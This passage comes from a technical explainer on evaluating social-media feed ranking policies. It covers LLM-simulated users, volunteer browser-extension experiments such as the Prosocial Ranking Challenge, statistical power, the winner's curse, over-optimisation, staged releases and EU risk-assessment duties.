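$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z \left|P(z\mid \text{new policy}) - P(z\mid \text{old policy})\right|$$

Here $z$ stands for each possible answer. If 30% answer "yes" under the old feed and 60% under the new one, the TVD is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3. The TVD is almost never exactly zero, because chance also produces differences. With 30 answers per feed and a true "yes" rate of 30% in both, the average TVD would be about 0.09. An evaluator can find this baseline by simulating the same feed twice.

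Lin and colleagues ran such tests with six language models and personas that initially included only age and sex. In one experiment, simulated survey respondents read a statement for or against making border security a priority and then said how high a priority reducing illegal immigration should be. In two others, a chatbot discussed a book or film with a positive or negative bias, and the simulated users said how likely they were to read or watch it. The negative controls included race, citizenship and political party.

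The answers to these questions differed substantially between treatments for most models. Two of the smaller models showed very little drift in the film experiment, possibly because they are worse at inferring a person's traits from a conversation. If so, better models may drift more. Drift could then be one reason the GPT-6 models overestimated the effect in UserArena, although Zhao and colleagues did not test for drift.

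Lin and colleagues' proposed repair is to specify more of the person in advance:

1. Simulate both treatments, and ask the simulated users about further traits, such as religion or reading habits.
2. For each persona, pool the answers from the two treatments and pick one at random.
3. Add that answer to the persona under both treatments.
4. Run the experiment again, and repeat until the negative controls are similar enough.

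In the housing example, each persona would then either follow housing policy or not, regardless of which feed it saw. The pooled answers would make 45% of the personas keen, halfway between 30% and 60%, so the repair can balance the two groups but still leave them unrepresentative of real users. An evaluator who has real data on the trait should use that data instead.

The repair steadily reduced the TVD in the later rounds of the survey experiment, and the estimated effects changed at first and then settled. But it did not always work:

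- Adding region, income, education and marital status first *increased* drift in several models. Religion and questions specific to the topic were more helpful.
- For GPT-OSS-20B, drift barely changed in the book and film conversations.
- Some controls were too insensitive. Answers about race or citizenship could stay the same while the estimated effect was still moving.
- Others may have been too sensitive. A conversation about a book can affect whether someone says they had heard of it before.
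- Some models often refused to answer, which can hide drift.

Gemini 3 Flash had a different problem. Its estimated effect in the immigration survey started close to zero and then fell to zero, probably because Google trains the model to stay neutral on sensitive subjects. This model's sample was small, but the result matters for testing political feeds, because a model that avoids taking sides may show no reaction to a change that would anger real people.

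Lin and colleagues showed that the repair made simulated effects more stable, but they did not run the same experiments with people, so they did not show that it made the effects more accurate. It is unclear how serious drift is for simulators that start from a detailed history of someone's behaviour, since these leave less for the model to invent. An evaluator can check for drift with negative controls, which take only a few extra questions per simulated user.

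### Changing the simulator

Another inexpensive check is to repeat the comparison with a different simulator. *UserSimCRS v2* (2025) did this for conversational recommenders, which suggest films through a chat. Three simulators, one with hand-written rules and two based on language models, each held 100 conversations with every recommender. Which recommenders scored best depended considerably on the simulator. Even when the same recommender came first, its scores could differ widely between simulators. One system scored 4.7 for the relevance of its recommendations with the rule-based simulator but 2.4 and 2.8 with the other two, which rarely gave any system more than 3.3.

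As with A/B Agent, results can change when a different language model plays the user. In Zhang, Wu and colleagues' *SimRec* (2026), a shopping assistant's nDCG was 1.01 points lower when Kimi-K2.6 played the user than when Qwen3.6-Plus did, and the accuracy of its final recommendations was 1.66 points lower. For comparison, the researchers' training method had improved nDCG by 3.2 points on one dataset and 1.8 on the other. They note that the difference does not establish which simulated user is more faithful.

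If two simulators score different policies highest, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is less informative, because language models are trained on much of the same text and may make the same errors in predicting how people behave.

### Critics and defenders

Larooij and Törnberg, whose simulated social network appeared in the previous section, also reviewed the wider field in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025). Their main conclusion, stated in the title of the 2026 journal version, is that validation is "the central challenge" for social simulations based on language models. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) similarly argues that researchers should check that a finding survives changes to the simulation before they publish it as a claim about society.

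The evidence from recommenders supports the critics. Many studies judge a simulator by how believable its users seem. For example, GPT-4o rated AlignUSER's film sessions 4.53 out of 5 for resembling a human's, and on a shopping site AlignUSER visited 5.1 pages per session, close to the real average of 5.3. Yet a version of the same system missed 98% of a policy's effect in UserArena, which an evaluator could not have predicted from either result.

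One reply from defenders, also made for explicit simulators, is that exploring possible effects does not require realistic users. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) calls it "tempting to think that we need very realistic user models" when using simulation to study a recommender's impact.

Another reply is that some systems are hard to test without simulation. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) points out that evaluating an interactive recommender, such as a conversational one, requires either real or simulated users. Logs from an earlier system can't show how users would have answered questions that system never asked.

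The best argument for simulators is that they should be judged against the available alternatives rather than perfection. In the ContextSim deployment, settings chosen using simulation did better than settings chosen using nDCG. If that result holds elsewhere, simulators could help decide which policies to test live, even if they often get the size of the effect wrong. It would not justify skipping the live test, and AlignUSER and ContextSim both describe simulated users as a complement to real feedback, not a replacement.

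### A blind test on past experiments

A platform with records of past A/B tests can measure a simulator's predictive validity directly. The procedure resembles the calibration of offline metrics, but a simulator has many more settings that its developers could adjust after seeing the answers. The predictions should therefore be blind:

1. **Collect the tests.** Take every A/B test from a chosen period that measured the relevant outcome. Include failures, tests that the platform stopped early, large changes and a few comparisons of identical policies.
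2. **Hide the results.** Someone outside the simulation team keeps them. The team receives only the policies, the items available at the time and user histories from before each test.
3. **Freeze the simulator.** Fix the model version, prompts, personas and number of sessions. Ma and colleagues also recommend recording every input, action and stated reason, so that others can trace an error later.
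4. **Record the predictions.** For each test, write down the predicted effect and a confidence interval, along with the negative controls and the result from a second language model.
5. **Compare.** Open the live results and score the simulator against simple alternatives, such as always predicting no effect and using the platform's existing offline metric.

The invented results below show why a check of a simulator has to include large changes and failures. Each effect is a change in the percentage of users who say their visit was worth their time.

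| Past test | Share of top ten items changed | Predicted effect | Live effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly higher weight on likes | 4% | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Slightly higher weight on replies | 6% | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Fewer repeated topics | 8% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Many more posts from strangers (stopped early) | 30% | +0.6 | −1.2 |
| New ranking based on surveys | 45% | +2.4 | +0.9 |

The simulator predicts the right direction in four tests out of five. However, its average error is 0.74 points, compared with 0.54 for always predicting no effect. The simulator is more accurate than that baseline for the three small changes (0.13 against 0.20) but much less accurate for the two large ones (1.65 against 1.05). If the platform had left out the test that it stopped early, the simulator would have predicted the right direction in every test.

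An evaluator with these results could use the simulator to compare small adjustments but should not trust it to evaluate a radically different objective. Five tests would be too few for a firm conclusion, though, and even with many more tests, the simulator's accuracy for large changes would remain uncertain if only a few of them involved large changes.

When a prediction is wrong, the records can help the team find the cause. Ma and colleagues suggest asking whether the simulated user departed from the persona, whether the persona or task was ambiguous, and whether the model would have acted differently on another run. They do this by comparing a person and a language model on the same task, and they stress that one such comparison can help with diagnosis but is not statistical validation. If the team changes the simulator as a result, it needs new tests to measure the new version's accuracy.

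Researchers outside a platform can try to predict the results of published experiments, but a language model's training data may already include those results. For example, the model could reproduce the reported effects of moving some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed in 2020 instead of simulating them. Unpublished tests avoid this problem, as do tests whose results came out after the model's training data ends. Recording a prediction before the next live test begins provides the cleanest evidence.

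## Testing on small groups of volunteers

Evaluators who cannot run A/B tests on a platform can instead recruit a small group of volunteers who agree to have their feeds re-ranked. They randomly assign each volunteer to the usual order or a candidate policy, and survey everyone before and after. The platform does not have to change anything. Unlike a log, this experiment records how people respond to posts that the platform would have ranked too low for them to see. It also measures real people's attitudes, which a simulator can only estimate.

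### How a browser extension re-ranks a feed

When someone opens a social media site, the browser requests a batch of posts from the platform's server and displays them. A *browser extension*, a small program that the participant installs, can change the batch on the way:

1. The extension intercepts the posts before the page displays them.
2. It sends their text to the researchers' server.
3. The server scores each post. The scoring methods in *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to such experiments, range from keyword matching to language models.
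4. The server returns a new order, sometimes with posts added or removed, and the page displays it.
5. The extension records what the participant views, likes and shares, and may insert survey questions between posts.

The control group's posts should make the same trip and come back unchanged, because a slower page could affect behaviour by itself.

Researchers receive the posts in the platform's order, but not the predictions behind that order. They could not test a cut in X's reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0 without building their own model to predict which users will reply to which posts. Extensions are better suited to testing objectives based on the content of posts.

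### Hostile posts on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser extension to test whether hostile political posts make people dislike the other party. *Science* published a later version as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X in a desktop browser for ten days in the summer of 2024. The extension left everyone's feed unchanged for the first three days.

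A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile and made up 10.6% of what participants normally saw. In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds, so that group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics, which raised exposure by 23%.

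The table compares treatment with control. Warmth and anger are on 100-point scales, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |
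| Share of viewed posts that people liked | 4.15%, against 4.96% | 5.46%, against 4.48% |
| Share of viewed posts that people reposted | 0.46%, against 0.74% | 1.07%, against 0.52% |

Warmth moved in opposite directions in the two experiments, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although the intervals for both next-day effects come close to zero. Most participants (74%) noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have been giving answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effects on anger were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment. Nobody measured whether the change in warmth lasted beyond the following day.

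The 2024 version reports no significant effect on engagement, but the data do not establish Piccardi and colleagues' conclusion that any effect would be small. The repost rate was 38% lower when volunteers saw fewer hostile posts and about twice as high when they saw more. Differences that large would matter to a platform, and the experiment was too small to show whether they were real.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

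The Prosocial Ranking Challenge compared several new objectives at once. It began in January 2024, when the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2024) issued a call for entries, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, offering $60,000 in prizes for ranking algorithms. The challenge drew 21 entries, and judges chose eight finalists.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment, which tested three of the entries and two rankers that the organisers chose. Between September 2024 and February 2025, 9,386 Americans used an extension that could re-rank Facebook, X and Reddit. About 2,700 of them kept the usual order, and about 1,400 were assigned to each ranker.

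The organisers' two rankers use classifiers from Jigsaw, a Google unit. *Uprank Bridging* scores a post by the average of six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* then subtracts half the post's score for divisive rhetoric, such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and half its score for toxicity, such as insults and threats. With invented scores for the three posts from the earlier example, the two formulas give different orders:

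| Post | Bridging | Divisive rhetoric | Toxicity | Uprank Bridging | Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political argument | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | **0.60** | 0.10 |
| Friend's photograph | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Housing explainer | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.55 | **0.50** |

An argument can be well reasoned and personal but also insulting, and only the second formula penalises the insults.

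The other three rankers added posts from outside the feed. *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes, such as a Republican defending abortion rights. *Diverse Approval* replaced posts about politics or social issues with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. *Add News* inserted stories from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed.

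The researchers registered ten main outcomes in advance, including hostility between parties, support for political violence, empathy, well-being, news knowledge, experiences on the platforms and time spent. The table gives each ranker's effect compared with the control group. Polarisation combines warmth towards each party with comfort about having friends in it. The experience index covers meaningful connections, useful learning and upsetting or harmful content. Both measures are in standard deviations, and the last three columns are in minutes a day. Bold marks effects significant at the 5% level.

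| Ranker | Polarisation | Experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |

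Across all five rankers, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations (p < 0.05). The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other party shrank by 1.5 points from about 40, though this decrease on its own is significant only at the 10% level. The re-ranked feeds had no significant overall effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy or support for violence.

The evidence that people's experiences got worse is stronger than the evidence that polarisation fell. The experience index fell by 0.038 (p < 0.01), and that result would remain significant after a strict correction for testing ten outcomes, while the fall in polarisation would not. The polarisation result still has some support, because four of the five rankers were designed to reduce polarisation and Stray and colleagues point to earlier field experiments that found shifts of similar size. They suspect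 that people's experiences got worse because Add News and Challenging Stereotypes showed them unpleasant news or uncomfortable views, or replaced posts they valued.

The organisers announced the results under the title *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, which is a fair description of the two rankers that significantly reduced polarisation. With those rankers, total time on the three platforms fell by 0.06 and 0.03 minutes a day, from about 8.5, and neither change was significant. The increase in time on X is less certain. The paper's summary gives it as 0.32 minutes for all five rankers together, but the same estimate appears for the two bridging rankers alone, and a simple average of the five is only 0.13. A few heavy users could also have strongly influenced the result, because before the experiment the average time on X was 5.8 minutes a day and the median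 was 0.2.

### How many volunteers a test needs

The rule of thumb given earlier, 16σ²/δ², is for a test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a true effect (80% *power*). Without rounding, and with the effect $d$ measured in standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

For an effect of 0.1, this gives about 1,570 people per group.

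Surveying participants before the experiment greatly reduces the number required, because most differences between people's political attitudes already exist at the start. If answers before and after the experiment have a correlation of ρ, adjusting for the first answer multiplies the required number by 1 − ρ². Dropouts increase the number who must be recruited. The table assumes a correlation of 0.8 and that 40% of participants complete the final survey, as in the Challenge.

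| Effect to detect | People per group, final survey only | With a survey before as well | Recruits per group, allowing for dropouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 140 | 350 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 565 | 1,410 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 2,260 | 5,650 |
| 0.03 | 17,440 | 6,280 | 15,700 |

A panel of 3,000 can detect an effect of 0.1, but a ranking change typically affects broad outcomes by less than half that much. A null result from such a panel is therefore weak evidence that a policy doesn't work.

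Even the Challenge was small for the effects it was designed to detect. The standard error of its pooled polarisation estimate was 0.012, which gives 80% power only for effects of at least 0.034. For single rankers, that threshold was about 0.05, and an estimate had to exceed about 0.033 to be significant. If every ranker's true effect were 0.027, any significant estimate would therefore have overstated it. The experiment is decent evidence that rankers of this kind can slightly reduce polarisation, but it cannot show which of the five is best.

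Estimates of statistical power based on a pilot study can be too high. From a pilot with 70 people, Piccardi and colleagues expected 95% power to detect effects of 2 to 2.5 degrees. The confidence intervals in their results imply a standard error of at least 1 degree, so 95% power would require an effect of at least about 3.6 degrees.

Recruiting volunteers is expensive. According to the Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update*, the team had budgeted $20 for each installation but found that advertisements cost $50 to $90, so it turned to market research firms. About 255,000 people started the screening survey, 17,000 installed the extension and 9,386 made the final sample. The total cost was more than $400,000, or about $43 for each person in the final sample.

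### Feeds that users describe themselves

Some social networks let outsiders supply a feed directly. On Bluesky, an open network, anyone can run a server that selects and orders posts, and users can choose the resulting *custom feed* inside the normal app. El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025), in *Bonsai*, a Princeton project presented at a 2026 conference, used this to let people write their own objectives. It builds a feed in four stages:

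1. *Planning.* A language model turns the user's description into a list of sources and rules, which the user can edit.
2. *Sourcing.* The program collects recent posts from those accounts, feeds and searches.
3. *Curating.* The model scores each post from 0 to 10 against the rules and drops those that score 0.
4. *Ranking.* The program combines relevance, recency and popularity, with weights that the user chooses.

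Fifteen people, all but one of them academics, used Bonsai for a median of 11 days and gave interviews before and after. They built 36 feeds, 15 of which included instructions to filter something out. Several participants liked being able to reply to a post without worrying that the system would show them more posts like it. Others found their wishes hard to put into words. One felt bad about writing explicit rules for an echo chamber, despite believing that ordinary feeds create one.

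The first feed fell short of expectations for six of the 15 volunteers, who either gave up on it or built another. In a separate check, annotators judged that 70% of posts were relevant to the user's instructions and that 7% should have been excluded.

With 15 people and no control group, the study cannot estimate effects on satisfaction or behaviour. Its interviews are useful at an earlier stage, for finding out whether an objective makes sense to the people it is supposed to serve. They show that people may avoid stating a preference they are ashamed of, which matters to anyone planning to rank by stated preferences.

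### How volunteers' feeds differ from a public release

People who let researchers record their browsing are unusual. In the Challenge, 62% of participants were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and 43% had a degree. Piccardi and colleagues also excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political, about a quarter of those they screened. An analysis in the *Science* version reweights participants to match X's users on party, education and race, but this cannot correct for their willingness to install the extension.

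The make-up of the sample can strongly affect the average result when groups react differently. The Challenge's average effect on news knowledge was close to zero (−0.024 standard deviations), but knowledge fell by 0.147 among participants who did not lean Democratic and rose by a non-significant 0.047 among Democrats. A sample with more Republicans would have shown a larger average fall. This was one of many subgroup comparisons, but the difference between the two groups was nearly four times its standard error.

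A re-ranker is also limited to the items the platform has already retrieved. In the Challenge, it received up to 50 posts at a time from X, whose own system starts with about 1,500. Ghasemian and colleagues faced the same limit on YouTube, where their language models could reorder only the 30 videos in the sidebar. Adding posts from elsewhere helps, but the result then depends on which posts the researchers have available as well as on the objective. Custom feeds avoid this because they can draw on posts from across the network.

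Browser extensions of this kind do not reach phone apps, where most social media use takes place. The Challenge accepted people who did as little as 30% of their social media use on a computer, and they would see the new ranking only during that use. Stray and colleagues reasonably expect this to make the measured effects too small. People may also react differently to the same posts on a phone, and correcting for time spent would not fix that.

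Finally, creators have no reason to change what they post for a few thousand volunteers. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking what kinds of posts spread, which gradually changes what is available to everyone. Stray and colleagues expect a public release to reduce polarisation further, because creators would write more constructive posts. Creators might instead learn to exploit the classifiers. The researchers had to drop a classifier meant to detect nuance because it mostly responded to comment length. If a platform had ranked posts by it, creators could have gained reach by writing longer posts.

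## Choosing among candidates and deciding what to release

A platform usually has more candidate objectives than it can test live. Every method for narrowing the list is sometimes wrong, so the evaluator needs to know how often each one is wrong and how serious the consequences are.

### What an offline screen saves

Say a team has 100 candidate objectives, 10 of which would improve the chosen outcome. An offline test passes 70% of those 10 and 20% of the other 90.

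| | Good | Bad | Total | Share that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10% |
| Pass the screen | 7 | 18 | 25 | 28% |
| Fail the screen | 3 | 72 | 75 | 4% |

Screening cuts the number of live tests from 100 to 25 and raises their success rate from 10% to 28%, but the team loses three of the ten good ideas. This is worthwhile if one improvement is worth less than the 25 live tests saved for each one lost. Screening is more clearly worthwhile if the team only has room for 25 live tests, because 25 candidates picked at random would include 2.5 good ones on average, compared with 7 after screening.

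Screening also makes live results more trustworthy. If 80% of good candidates and 2.5% of bad ones pass a live test, testing all 100 would approve 8 good and about 2 bad, so 22% of approvals would be mistakes. Screening first lowers that to 7%, assuming offline and live errors are independent.

A second screen with the same pass rates would cut the 25 candidates to 8 or 9, about 5 of them good. This assumes that the two screens make independent errors, but two metrics computed from the same log will tend to pass the same bad candidates. Pass rates can also differ between kinds of candidate. If the screen passes 70% of good adjustments to the old formula but only 20% of good new objectives, it is no better than choosing at random among the new objectives.

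### Why the winner usually disappoints

A measured gain is the true gain plus noise, so the candidate with the highest measurement is likely to have had good luck. This is the *winner's curse*. *Shrinkage* corrects for it by pulling each measurement towards the average for similar candidates:

$$\text{estimated true gain} = m + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+s^2}\,(\text{measured gain}-m)$$

$m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of true effects, which the team can estimate from past experiments, and $s$ is the standard error of the measurement. If true effects average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the standard error is 2, the fraction is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. A measured gain of 3 then gives an estimated true gain of 0.6, with about a 25% chance that the policy makes things worse.

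The curse gets worse as the team tries more candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses a standard result that the largest of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution averages at most $\sqrt{2\ln N}$. For 100 draws, this limit is about 3.0 and the actual average is about 2.5. So if a team measured 100 candidates that had no true effect, with normal noise of standard deviation 2, the best would typically appear to gain about 5.

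*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes overestimating the chosen option from *regret*, the loss from not choosing the best one. With 100 candidates, true gains with a standard deviation of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 2, the winner's measured gain averages 5.6 but its true gain averages only 1.1, an overestimate of 4.5. The best candidate's true gain averages 2.5, so the regret is 1.4. Shrinkage corrects the overestimate, but it can't reduce the regret when all measurements are equally noisy, because their order stays the same. When the noise differs, shrinkage can change the order. For example, a measured gain of 1.5 with a noise of 0.5 shrinks to 1.2, which is higher than the 0.6 above.

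The measured gain from a radically new objective is difficult to shrink correctly, because past experiments mostly involved small changes. If the true effects of radical changes have a standard deviation of 3, the measured gain of 3 shrinks only to 2.1. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) allows for such differences by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor in addition to the one learned from all the experiments. It rules out large-scale replication as too expensive, but a team can still repeat the tests of its few final candidates.

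The same bias affects a team's estimate of its total impact. According to *MUSE* (2025), Lee and Shen showed in 2018 that adding up only the significant A/B results can inflate that estimate.

### Over-optimisation

Fresh data can show that a candidate scored well by chance, but they don't remove an evaluator's systematic errors. *Over-optimisation* occurs when a policy tuned against an offline metric or simulator comes to exploit those errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example about language models that applies equally well to a feed, in which the proxy score is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious feature.

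| Output | Share before tuning | True quality | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Before tuning, the proxy looks excellent because its correlation with true quality is 0.88. But a system tuned to maximise the proxy would produce only C, which would raise the average proxy score from 0.55 to 0.64 and lower true quality from 0.74 to 0.40. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a score can be accurate on average and still lead optimisation to concentrate on the cases it overrates.

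This problem can't be detected from the score being optimised. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites experiments on language models by Gao and colleagues in which the proxy score kept rising after quality, as judged by a separate standard, had begun to fall. In work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues' learned simulator overrated a manipulative policy by a factor of two. The risk probably grows with how much is tuned, since a formula with ten weights is less able to exploit flaws in the score than a large neural network.

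A gain that disappears under a second evaluator is a warning sign. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents to carry out tasks for a user played by a language model. When that simulated user gave nearly the same responses every time, the agents' performance stayed stable with it but rose and then fell when a different model played the user. Agents trained with a more varied simulated user scored lower in training but eventually did better with the different model.

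Scores also change between evaluators for other reasons. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, the change of simulated user that lowered nDCG also raised recall by 0.78 points. Comparisons across simulators should therefore use the candidate's *gain over the old policy* under each one, not its raw scores.

Behaviour outside the range of the logged data is another warning sign. The tuned policy may favour items the log rarely contains, repeat one format, or change much more of the top ten than earlier candidates did. Reading a sample of the feeds often helps show what the policy is doing.

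### Keeping the evaluator honest

The earlier advice to score a policy in a second simulator also applies to offline metrics. The team should use the second evaluator sparingly, because if they adjust the policy after each evaluation, that evaluator becomes another tuning target.

Averaging several evaluators helps less when their errors are correlated. If $k$ evaluators have errors of equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is ρ + (1 − ρ)/k times that of a single evaluator. With ρ = 0.5, five evaluators leave 60% of the variance, and adding more cannot reduce it below 50%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that even models with different pretraining share some failures.

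*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proposes training the simulator against an adversary that searches for the policy whose simulated value differs most from its real value. This directly targets the risk that a policy will exploit the simulator's errors. But an evaluator who has only logs can't reliably measure the real value of a policy whose choices the logs barely cover, and the simulator's worst errors may be on such policies.

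*Pessimism* means ranking candidates by the low end of their plausible range. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) notes that this reduces overestimates but increases underestimates. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) cites work by Jeunen and Goethals in which pessimistic estimates robustly improved recommendation performance, and extends the approach from single items to ranked lists. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) points out that pessimism makes no difference when every option is equally uncertain.

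A limit on distance from the logging policy serves a similar purpose. Chapagain suggests either capping a policy's support burden or using the smallest penalty that excludes policies whose burden is unacceptable. With unlimited data, the policy chosen under the penalty falls short of the best policy by at most the penalty multiplied by the best policy's burden. With a penalty of 0.01, the shortfall could be 0.02 if that burden is 2, but 0.40 if it is 40. The possible shortfall is therefore largest when the best policy is very different from the logging policy.

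Conservative offline training can also cause problems later if a model keeps learning. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), language models trained more conservatively offline exploited their reward model more when they continued learning. The measured damage was 31 at low conservatism, 43 at medium and 146 at high. The offline training had narrowed the models' responses and pushed those responses outside the reward model's data. The study didn't cover recommenders, but its results are a reason to keep checking any policy that retrains after release.

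Pessimism is better suited to deciding what to release than what to test. If candidate A has an estimated gain of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.3, and B has 1.5 with a standard error of 1.5, A is the safer release. B may be the more useful test because the team has more to learn about it, as long as its possible harms are small.

### When the evidence conflicts

If two tests measure the same outcome and have independent errors, the team can combine them by weighting each result by one over its squared standard error. The prior expectation from past experiments gets a weight in the same way. Suppose true effects average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the offline estimate is +3 with a noise of 2, and a volunteer test gives −1 with a noise of 1:

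$$\frac{0\times 1 + 3\times 0.25 + (-1)\times 1}{1 + 0.25 + 1} = -0.11$$

A simple average of the two results would have been +1. The formula accounts only for random error, so the team should first allow for known biases, such as the old policy's advantage on its own logs.

This calculation doesn't apply when the tests measure different outcomes. If clicks fall but survey answers improve, the team should decide by the outcome it chose in advance and treat the other as a proxy or a limit on harm. Chou shows how much weight a proxy should get relative to the main metric. A stricter launch threshold shifts weight toward precise proxies, possibly away from ones that better match the main metric. The worse a team's proxies are, the fewer and larger its tests should be. Teams with survey-based objectives will often have poor proxies, which makes offline screening more valuable to them because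 they can run fewer tests.

Limits on harm need a different standard of proof. Suppose a policy is allowed to raise harassment reports by no more than 1%, and a test finds a rise of 0.4% with a 95% interval from −1.2% to 2.0%. The rise isn't statistically significant, but the true rise could be twice the limit. The policy should pass only if the whole interval is below 1%. If the estimate stayed at 0.4%, narrowing the interval enough would take about seven times as many users.

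Each additional limit also makes a harmless policy more likely to fail. If a harmless policy has a 95% chance of meeting each of ten independent limits, it has only about a 60% chance of meeting all ten. A team should therefore reserve strict limits for serious harms and investigate minor breaches before rejecting a policy.

### A staged release

A *staged release* gives the new policy to more and more users, with a decision before each increase. The table shows an invented plan for a platform with 10 million users. The first three live stages, which go up to 50% of users, each have a control group of equal size. The last stage keeps 5% of users on the old policy. The effects are in standard deviations and are calculated with the earlier rule of thumb. In this example, 0.6% of users answer the survey.

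| Stage | Smallest detectable effect on behaviour | Smallest detectable effect on survey answers | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run: the new policy ranks real visits, but users see the old ranking | – | – | Find bugs, delays and strange recommendations |
| 1% of users | 0.013 | 0.16 | Catch severe harms |
| 10% | 0.004 | 0.05 | Measure the main outcome |
| 50% | 0.002 | 0.02 | Check smaller groups |
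| 95% | 0.004 | 0.05 | Follow long-term effects |

The 1% stage could detect a surge in harassment reports but not the survey improvement that a typical new objective might bring. A good result there only justifies moving to the next stage. Effects that depend on many people having the new policy, such as changes in what creators post, may not appear until later. Releasing the policy to whole regions at a time can help reveal them.

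The team should write down its stopping rules before the first stage. If it checks a policy with no effect at ten evenly spaced points, using a 5% significance level each time, it has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Using a level of about 1% at each check lowers the overall chance to 5%. For severe harms, the team may prefer to accept more false alarms.

It should be easier to stop a test early for harm than for success, because early benefits can fade. But a rule that stops every test when engagement falls would have stopped YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos. A team that expects clicks to fall by 2% could stop the test if they fall by 4%, and rely on separate limits to catch harm. An engineer on duty should be able to restore the old policy immediately, although that may not undo the new policy's effects on people's opinions or habits.

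### What to put on record

The record should contain the exact policy and objective, the dates of the data, and every candidate the team tried, because correcting for the winner's curse requires knowing the number of candidates. Chapagain's method also produces a support report for this record, listing the estimated value, support burden, effective sample size, largest weight, share of recommendations outside the log's support, and changes in the use of each candidate generator.

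The team should write down its predictions before the live test starts. For the measured gain of 3, it would record the shrunken estimate of 0.6 and an 80% interval from about −0.5 to 1.7. It would also include the expected effect on each limit and the result that would change its mind. Over 50 tests, about 40 live results should fall inside their 80% intervals, after allowing for noise in the live results. If only 25 do, the team has been overconfident. The team can also use these records to calibrate offline metrics and run blind tests of simulators.

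The record should give the reasons for each decision to continue or stop, and any objections to it. Otherwise a later reader can't tell whether the team followed its rules or changed them after seeing the results.

### The EU's duty to assess risks before deployment

European Union law requires the largest platforms to carry out part of this process. Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year and before deploying functions "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

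Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces Article 34 in full. The risks it covers include illegal content and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and well-being. Platforms must consider how the design of their recommenders influences these risks, keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over on request. Article 34 does not prescribe a test method or give a numerical threshold for a critical impact. Article 35 requires effective mitigation and lists testing and adapting recommenders among the possible measures.

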